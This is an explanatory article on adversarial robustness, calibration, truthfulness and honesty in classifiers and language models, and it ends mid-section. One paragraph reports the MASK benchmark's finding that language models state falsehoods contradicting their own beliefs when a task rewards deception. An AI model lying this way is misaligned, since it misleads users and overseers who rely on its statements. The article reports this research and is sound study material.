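# Does robustness to input perturbations make models more truthful or better calibrated?

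## What do robustness, calibration, truthfulness and honesty each measure?

A perturbation is a very small change to a model's input that should not change the right answer, such as adding noise to an image's pixels or rewording a question. Machine-learning models can still change their answers in response. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input perturbed on purpose, within a set limit, to make the model err. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from the worst perturbed version of each training example that an attack can find within the limit. Standard training uses only unperturbed examples.

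A model's ability to keep its answers under attack is separate from how accurate its reported probabilities are, how well it detects its own errors, and how often it says false things. Each property has its own test, and most of the definitions come from research on classifiers.

A classifier takes an input *x* and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each of *K* possible classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the scores for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model's answer is "cat", the most probable class, and its confidence is 0.84. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that language models have the same structure. The input is the text so far, and the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words)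 that could come next.

### Robustness

The standard formulation, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixes a set *S* of perturbations the attacker may use. For images, *S* usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than some limit ε. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel value at once by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, define the set with a general norm, which could instead limit the total length of the change, and call ε the perturbation budget.

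Adversarial training is then a minimax problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *y* for the right label, *D* for the distribution that examples come from, and *L* for the loss, which grows as the model gives the right label less probability. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation δ that gives the highest loss on each example. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average of those worst losses low.

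Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point inside the allowed set and changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If a step leaves the set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats this process several times.

If PGD falls well short of the true maximum loss, a model will look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only the gradient would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly under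 the strongest attack tried. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible perturbations, because a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, reached 46%.

Robust accuracy counts a model's answer only if it is both stable and correct. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measure stability alone, as the size of the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model's output on *x* + δ differ from its output on *x*. This measure doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust even though it is wrong about every picture of anything else. For language models, the nearest counterpart is consistency, which means giving the same answer, correct or not, to differently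 worded versions of a question or on repeated tries.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

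where Ŷ is the model's answer, *Y* the right answer and P̂ the confidence. No finite test can check this directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. Evaluators therefore sort the *n* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

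$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at two levels of confidence.

| Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident on the 60 predictions and underconfident on the other 40. These errors partly cancel in a signed average, so overall confidence (0.81) exceeds overall accuracy (0.77) by only 0.04.

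Cancellation can also happen inside a bin. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the same model and answers would have had an ECE of 0.04. ECE figures from different papers are comparable only if the binning matches, and it often differs slightly. For example, Guo and colleagues use 15 bins and the average confidence in each, while Ledda and colleagues use the midpoint of each bin.

A low ECE also doesn't imply many correct answers. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had an accuracy of 49.6%. After a simple recalibration, its ECE was between 0.014 and 0.032, so its probabilities reflected its accuracy even though it still got about half its answers wrong.

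### Why log loss rewards the true probability

Most classifiers train on log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who reports 0.80 has an expected log loss of 0.50. Reporting 0.95 raises the expected loss to 0.64, because the loss is large in the one case in five when the event doesn't happen. Reporting 0.60 raises it to 0.59. In general, if the true probability is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest only when *p* = *q*.

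Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when a forecaster can get the best expected result only by reporting the probability they believe. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster who believes 0.8 does equally well by reporting 0.51 or 0.99, since both rank the same answer first. Some natural-looking scores are not proper at all. If the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports *p* expects a reward of 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is highest when they report complete certainty.

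Many networks come out overconfident even though they train on a loss that favours true probabilities. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and values of 4% to 10% were typical across their datasets. They attribute this to overfitting. A proper score is guaranteed to favour true probabilities over the whole distribution, but training uses a finite sample. Once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to log loss, so accuracy improved as the probabilities got worse. Mattei and Loureiro think the full picture is more complicated, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration does not steadily improve or worsen as the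 number of parameters grows. Adversarial training changes the incentive itself, because it applies log loss to worst-case inputs and so no longer rewards the true probability on clean ones.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most popular fix for overconfidence, leaves the network unchanged and divides all the logits by one constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the scores 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. "Cat" still has the highest score, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores, so accuracy stays the same. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, towards 1/*K* in the limit, and temperatures below 1 raise it towards certainty.

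Engineers choose *T* by minimising log loss on a labelled set that the network did not train on. Fitting this single parameter cut the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Guo and colleagues found that it generally beat methods with many more parameters on the image datasets. It can fail when the labelled set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no errors on that set, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the fitted model becomes more overconfident than the original.

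Temperature scaling also matters for comparing training methods. If an adversarially trained network has a lower ECE than a standard one, but the difference disappears once each has its own fitted temperature, then adversarial training used considerable compute to achieve what fitting a single constant would have. A difference that remains after scaling is more interesting, because fitting a temperature to the standard network would not have produced it.

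For language models, Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns predictions of the next piece of text, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right. Citing earlier work, they report that models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) both risk making calibration worse.

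### Selective prediction and error ranking

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. The remaining cases go to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the 100-prediction example, answering everything gives a risk of 23%. Answering only at 0.95 confidence gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 15% (9 errors in 60 answers).

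Moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) plots one for a CIFAR-10 network that is about 95% accurate when it answers everything. At 80% coverage, the network's risk falls to about 0.5%. A user can either set the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the first approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, their method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right class would be missing from the model's top five guesses no more than 2% of the time, at almost 60% coverage.

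Risk at a given coverage depends partly on the model's overall accuracy, so it is awkward for comparing models that differ in accuracy. AUROC largely removes that dependence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The 100-prediction model has 77 correct answers and 23 wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.64.

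Now recalibrate that model perfectly, by changing 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.60 to 0.65. The ECE falls from 0.08 to zero, while the AUROC is still 0.64, because the order of the answers has not changed. Calibration and error ranking are different achievements, and Galil and colleagues give a pair of imaginary stock-market models that pull them fully apart:

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
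|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 |

Model A always reports its average accuracy, 95%, as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 5% of cases it gets wrong. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is automatically calibrated, but the forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness. Model B is badly calibrated, but all its errors have a confidence of 0.40, so a user can avoid them by ignoring predictions at that level.

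Real models show a milder version of the split. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found a loose tendency for higher AUROC to go with lower ECE (a rank correlation of −0.44). The correlation varied by architecture family, from −0.74 among ResNets to +0.76 among XCiTs, where the models that ranked their errors better tended to be worse calibrated.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one input, but with three or more classes it can change the order of confidence between inputs. For example, an input with class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has higher confidence than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At *T* = 0.5 the two confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the order flips. Galil and colleagues report that scaling improved AUROC for most of their models but tended to lower it for the overconfident ones, which needed a temperature above 1. *What Does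 It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds only modest improvements in ranking, too small to close the gap to a perfect ordering. It seems safest to treat temperature scaling as a fix for calibration and to measure its effect on ranking case by case.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A classifier outputs a label and a probability. A system that writes sentences makes statements, and two more properties apply to those. Truthfulness is the tendency to state what is true and avoid stating what is false. Honesty is stating what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put both into logical form, together with a property of the beliefs themselves:

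- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: for every *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: for every *S*, if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs is truthful. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods it believes, and a system can still lie even when its beliefs are accurate. A system that never says anything is trivially honest and truthful, so a useful test must also measure how often the model gives a substantive answer. Evans and colleagues include good calibration in their description of a "broadly truthful" system, but they use "truthful" alone to mean only avoiding falsehoods.

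Honesty is hard to assess because it depends on what a model believes, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the language models of 2021 had beliefs. They preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the world without a theory of machine belief. They also noted that if only honesty were enforced, a system could pass by coming to believe whatever falsehood was convenient.

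In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, then give the model a task that creates an incentive to misstate that fact. If the model's statement contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie. They score accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). A model whose neutral answers keep changing counts as having no belief, so stable answers are necessary for testing honesty but aren't evidence of it.

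Each property compares a different pair of things, and so each test needs different materials.

| Property | What it compares | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Output with output, before and after a perturbation | A set of perturbations; no right answers, unless the measure is robust accuracy |
| Calibration | Probability with frequency | Right answers, and many predictions, since a single one cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated |
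| Truthfulness | Statement with world | Right answers |
| Honesty | Statement with belief | An estimate of what the model believes |

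## Does training against perturbations cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images fell further each time they raised the perturbation limit.

| Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
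|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network misclassified 20.4% of unperturbed images, compared with 7.8% for the network without adversarial training. Filling half of each training batch with unperturbed images raised accuracy on unperturbed images by five percentage points but lowered accuracy on perturbed images by four.

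With few training images, adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed images, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This benefit might be expected, because adversarial examples are extra training data that teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter. But the benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually became a loss. Tsipras and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation that would hold even with unlimited data.

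### An example where the cost is unavoidable

They constructed a classification problem with two equally likely labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input has one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature agrees with the label with probability *p*. Each weak feature is a normally distributed number with variance 1, whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

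With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 51% of the time. But averaging the 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average.

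Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But moving each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label shifts their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape the problem. If its clean error is at most δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

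$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy is at most 19%.

The 19% comes from counting cases. Among 10,000 clean inputs, about 500 have a strong feature that disagrees with the label, while their weak features still point to the right answer. The attack leaves an ordinary input's strong feature right but makes its weak features point the wrong way, so the classifier can't distinguish it from one of those 500. If the classifier follows the strong feature, it gets the attacked input right and the clean one wrong. A classifier with 1% clean error makes only 100 errors on the 10,000 inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of the 500 cases, or 20%. It therefore gets at most 20% of the attacked inputs with a correct strong feature right, and those are 95% of all inputs, which gives 19%. In the other 5%, every feature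 points to the wrong label after the attack, and answering correctly there would reduce clean accuracy even more.

Each percentage point of clean accuracy given up can therefore raise robust accuracy by as much as 19 points. Robust accuracy is at most 76% when clean error is 4%, and at most 95% when clean error is 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training finds this solution for a simple linear classifier. It gives the weak features no weight because, under attack, they indicate the wrong class on average. Standard training produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

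The example also shows why measuring calibration cannot detect the loss of accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature can report 95% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, even under attack. A classifier that combines all the features correctly is also calibrated on clean inputs, but makes less than a fiftieth as many errors. Log loss does distinguish the two, at about 0.20 for the strong feature alone and below 0.005 for all the features together. AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions by confidence also distinguishes them, since it is only 0.5 for the strong feature alone.

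Real images may not resemble this example. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. The standard classifier used even pixels that were very weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose relationship to the label fell below a certain strength. They also obtained robustness without any attacks by running standard training on only the most predictive pixels. Adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the theory predicts.

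### Boundary error and the TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two groups:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary, where its answer changes. In the 8/255 results above, standard training gave 7.8% natural error and 92.2% boundary error. Adversarial training raised natural error to 20.4% and lowered boundary error to 37.7%.

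The split suggests a training loss with a separate term for each kind of error. Zhang and colleagues call their version TRADES:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here *f*θ(*x*) is the network's set of class probabilities. The left-hand term is ordinary log loss on the clean input. The right-hand term is large when an allowed perturbation can greatly change the output. It doesn't involve the label *y*, so it penalises instability in wrong answers as well as right ones. The original form of adversarial training has a single term, which is log loss on the perturbed input.

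The weight 1/λ sets the price of stability. Near zero, TRADES is standard training. At very high values, the best strategy is to give every input the same output. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a small network on CIFAR-10:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At higher values, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss also depends heavily on the task.

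The loss of accuracy also depends on the training method. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the original adversarial training reached 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. TRADES with a weight of 1 did better on both, reaching 88.6% and 49.1%, so at least part of the original method's accuracy loss was avoidable.

### Does the usual definition of robustness create the conflict?

Zhang and colleagues also give a toy example of the tradeoff. The inputs are points on a line, and the right label alternates between stripes of width ε, which is also how far the attacker can move a point. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error but 100% robust error, since the attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%.

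This result depends on holding the classifier to the old label after the attacker has moved the point to a place where a different label is right. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that a subtler version of the same mistake affects adversarial training in general. They write *p*(*y*|*x*) for the true probability of each label given the input, and *p*θ(*y*|*x*) for the model's estimate. The usual robust error compares the model's estimate at a perturbed point *x*′ with the true probabilities at the original point *x*. Their alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), uses the true probabilities at *x*′:

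$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *x*′ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of *x*. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one picture and 0.7 for a slightly altered copy. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities is as good as possible and answers "cat" both times. The usual definition still gives it an error of 0.12 on the copy, because it compares the model's 0.7 with the original picture's 0.9, while SCORE gives it an error of zero. So under the usual definition even the true probabilities are not optimally robust, and training favours a model whose probabilities vary too little across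 nearby inputs.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly. They prove that if a distance metric replaces KL, SCORE lies between |*R* − *C*| and *R* + *C*, where *R* is the usual robust error and *C* measures how much the true probabilities vary among nearby inputs. Lowering *R* reduces both bounds at first, but pushing it below *C* raises the lower bound. Their main practical change was to replace KL with squared error in existing methods. For one 28-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%.

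That is a useful gain, but it leaves most of the gap in place, and Pang and colleagues accept that a tradeoff remains when training data are limited. The redefinition also doesn't refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. When Pang and colleagues count right and wrong answers, they assume that the most probable label is the same everywhere within the attacker's reach, which isn't true in the example with strong and weak features. There, an attacked input looks more like a typical member of the other class, so SCORE would treat the "wrong" answer as correct. The disagreement is therefore about whether real images satisfy the assumption.

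### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images with different labels are in four datasets. For each training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031 (8/255). In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was three times the limit after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. The distances from test images to training images with different labels were slightly larger.

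They then prove that separation makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than *r*, it stays within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Its clean and robust accuracy are therefore both 100%. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply here, because their weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded and make the two classes overlap.

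The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from examples. Constructing it requires knowing the full extent of each class, including images that are in no dataset. Photographs also tend to differ greatly in at least one pixel whatever they show, so a finite collection could be well separated even if its labels were random. Separation therefore rules out one reason for a tradeoff, but it is little evidence of how hard the robust classifier is to find.

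Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right on 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, it was right on 93% and 44%. The standard network's clean accuracy was only 6 points lower on test images than on training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped considerably on SVHN. With one TRADES setting, it raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for the best standard network. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where every robust network's clean accuracy stayed at least 7 points below the standard network's.

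### More training data

If poor generalisation is the problem, more data should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Researchers now generate extra images with models trained on the original training set. Pang and colleagues list CIFAR-10 results from several groups for the same 70-layer architecture. Without generated images, it reached 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy. With a million, it reached 86.9% and 63.6%, and with 100 million, 88.7% and 66.1%. The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the extra images may not explain all of the improvement.

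Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% robust accuracy using 300 million generated images. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to predict the effect of further scaling. Predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

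In a small study by the same group, people classified no more than about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. One attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. This weakens the argument from separation. Although the images in CIFAR-10 are far apart, a change of 8/255 can sometimes produce an image that people would put in a different class. Such an attack isn't a proper perturbation, because it changes the right answer, and a classifier that keeps its old answer is making a mistake.

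### How large is the gap now?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 RobustBench models with standard ones. For each dataset, the table gives the most robust model, the best standard model of any architecture, and the average clean accuracy lost by robust models whose architecture has a published standard result.

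| Dataset and limit | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best standard model: clean accuracy | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 6 points less accurate than the best standard one, so it makes about 13 times as many errors on ordinary images. But the best standard models often have newer designs and much more training data, so comparing models with the same architecture better shows the effect of adversarial training. That comparison is still rough, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources. For some ImageNet architectures, he chose the original training recipe over an improved one, which makes the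 loss look smaller. At least one robust ImageNet model had clean accuracy 0.4 points above the standard figure for its architecture.

The clean accuracy gap between robust and standard models is narrowing on ImageNet. The average for new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard result rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. RobustBench has no models newer than 2024, but researchers have since continued to treat the tradeoff as unsolved. In *Robust Alignment*, a 2026 paper on reducing it, two of the strongest earlier methods used for comparison reach 81% to 82% clean accuracy and about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 81.7% clean accuracy with a similar network in 2019, so much of the progress at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard seems to come from larger networks and more data.

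### One network compared with many

Comparing many different models can suggest that robustness comes with higher accuracy, even when adversarial training lowers each model's accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found both patterns on ImageNet. Adversarial training cut average accuracy from 82% to 74% in 11 matched pairs, yet accuracy and robustness were positively correlated across 326 models.

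Four CIFAR-10 results from Pang and colleagues show how this can happen. Each network trained with two values of the TRADES weight.

| Network | Weight on stability | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 3 | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| 28 layers | 4 | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| 70 layers | 3 | 89.01% | 63.35% |
| 70 layers | 4 | 88.57% | 63.74% |

Within each network, the higher weight lowered clean accuracy by about half a point and raised robust accuracy. The larger network did better on both measures at either weight, and across all four rows clean and robust accuracy had a correlation of about +0.5. That correlation also reflects differences in network size, so someone deciding whether to train a particular network adversarially needs the comparison within that network.

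## Why does adversarial training change a classifier's confidence?

Adversarial training applies log loss to attacked inputs, so predicting the true probability on clean inputs no longer minimizes the training loss. Ledda and colleagues derived the prediction that does minimize it for a two-class problem and found that it is less confident than the true probability.

### The best report under attack

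Among examples with the same input *x*, a share *z* belongs to class A and the rest to class B. The classifier gives class A the probability α. Under standard training, the best value of α is *z*.

Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. If the label is A, the probability of A falls from α to α − β. If the label is B, the attacker pushes the other way, and the probability of B falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − β. The average log loss on these examples is then

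$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta}=\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the best probability to report for A is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.82. The classifier answers "A" and is right 90% of the time on clean inputs, but its confidence is 82%. If it reported the true 0.9, the attacker could reduce the probability of B from 0.1 to zero in the one case in ten where B is correct, and the loss would be infinite. At 0.82, the attacker leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.72 when the label is A and 0.08 when it is B, which matches the 9 to 1 ratio of the labels.

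The true probability and the best reported probability differ by β(2*z* − 1). This gap is zero when the two classes are equally likely, and it grows as the label becomes more predictable or the attacker becomes stronger. As β approaches 0.5, the best reported probability approaches 0.5 for every input.

Ledda and colleagues state the result in terms of entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the example, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes. They prove that the ideal adversarially trained classifier never has lower entropy on a clean input than the ideal standard one.

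### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation assumes unlimited data, so that each input occurs many times with both labels in their true proportions. In a real training set, each image usually occurs once with one label, so *z* is effectively 1. The second term of the loss then disappears and leaves −log(α − β), which keeps falling until α reaches 1. If a network has enough capacity to fit each training image separately, minimizing this loss therefore doesn't limit its confidence on those images.

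It also assumes two classes. With ten classes, the same algebra would imply that the classifier gives every class a probability of more than β, so with β = 0.05 it would give an obvious picture of a cat more than a 5% chance of being a truck. A real attacker cannot lower a class's probability by five percentage points when that probability is only 0.1%, so β cannot be the same for every class.

A fixed β is doubtful even with two classes. Ledda and colleagues allow the attacker a different strength in each direction, then use the larger value for both, regardless of the classifier's predicted probabilities. But a perturbation acts on a network's logits, and the softmax turns a given change in logits into a smaller change in probability near 0 or 1. Suppose the attacker can change the difference between the two logits by 1 in either direction. If the classifier assigns 0.9 to the likely class,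 the attacker can take 0.13 from that class but only 0.06 from the unlikely one. With *z* = 0.9, the loss is then lowest when the classifier assigns about 0.96 to the likely class, which is overconfident. More extreme logits make the probabilities harder to move, and this protection outweighs the extra loss when the unlikely label is correct.

Real networks can also respond by making their logits change less between nearby inputs, which tends to bring the logits closer together and lower confidence, so we can't tell from the algebra alone whether confidence will rise or fall.

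The last assumption is that a perturbation leaves the true probabilities unchanged. Pang and colleagues' objection to the usual definition of robust error also applies here. If the attacked copy of a cat picture is more ambiguous than the original, the label "cat" overstates how certain its class is, and a network that memorises such labels will be overconfident on attacked inputs.

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only two classes and assume training reaches its theoretical optimum, and they offer the result as a guide for experiments.

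### Calibration of 23 robust networks

They tested the prediction on 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images from each dataset. Ordinary ECE cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so they used a signed version that omits the absolute value.

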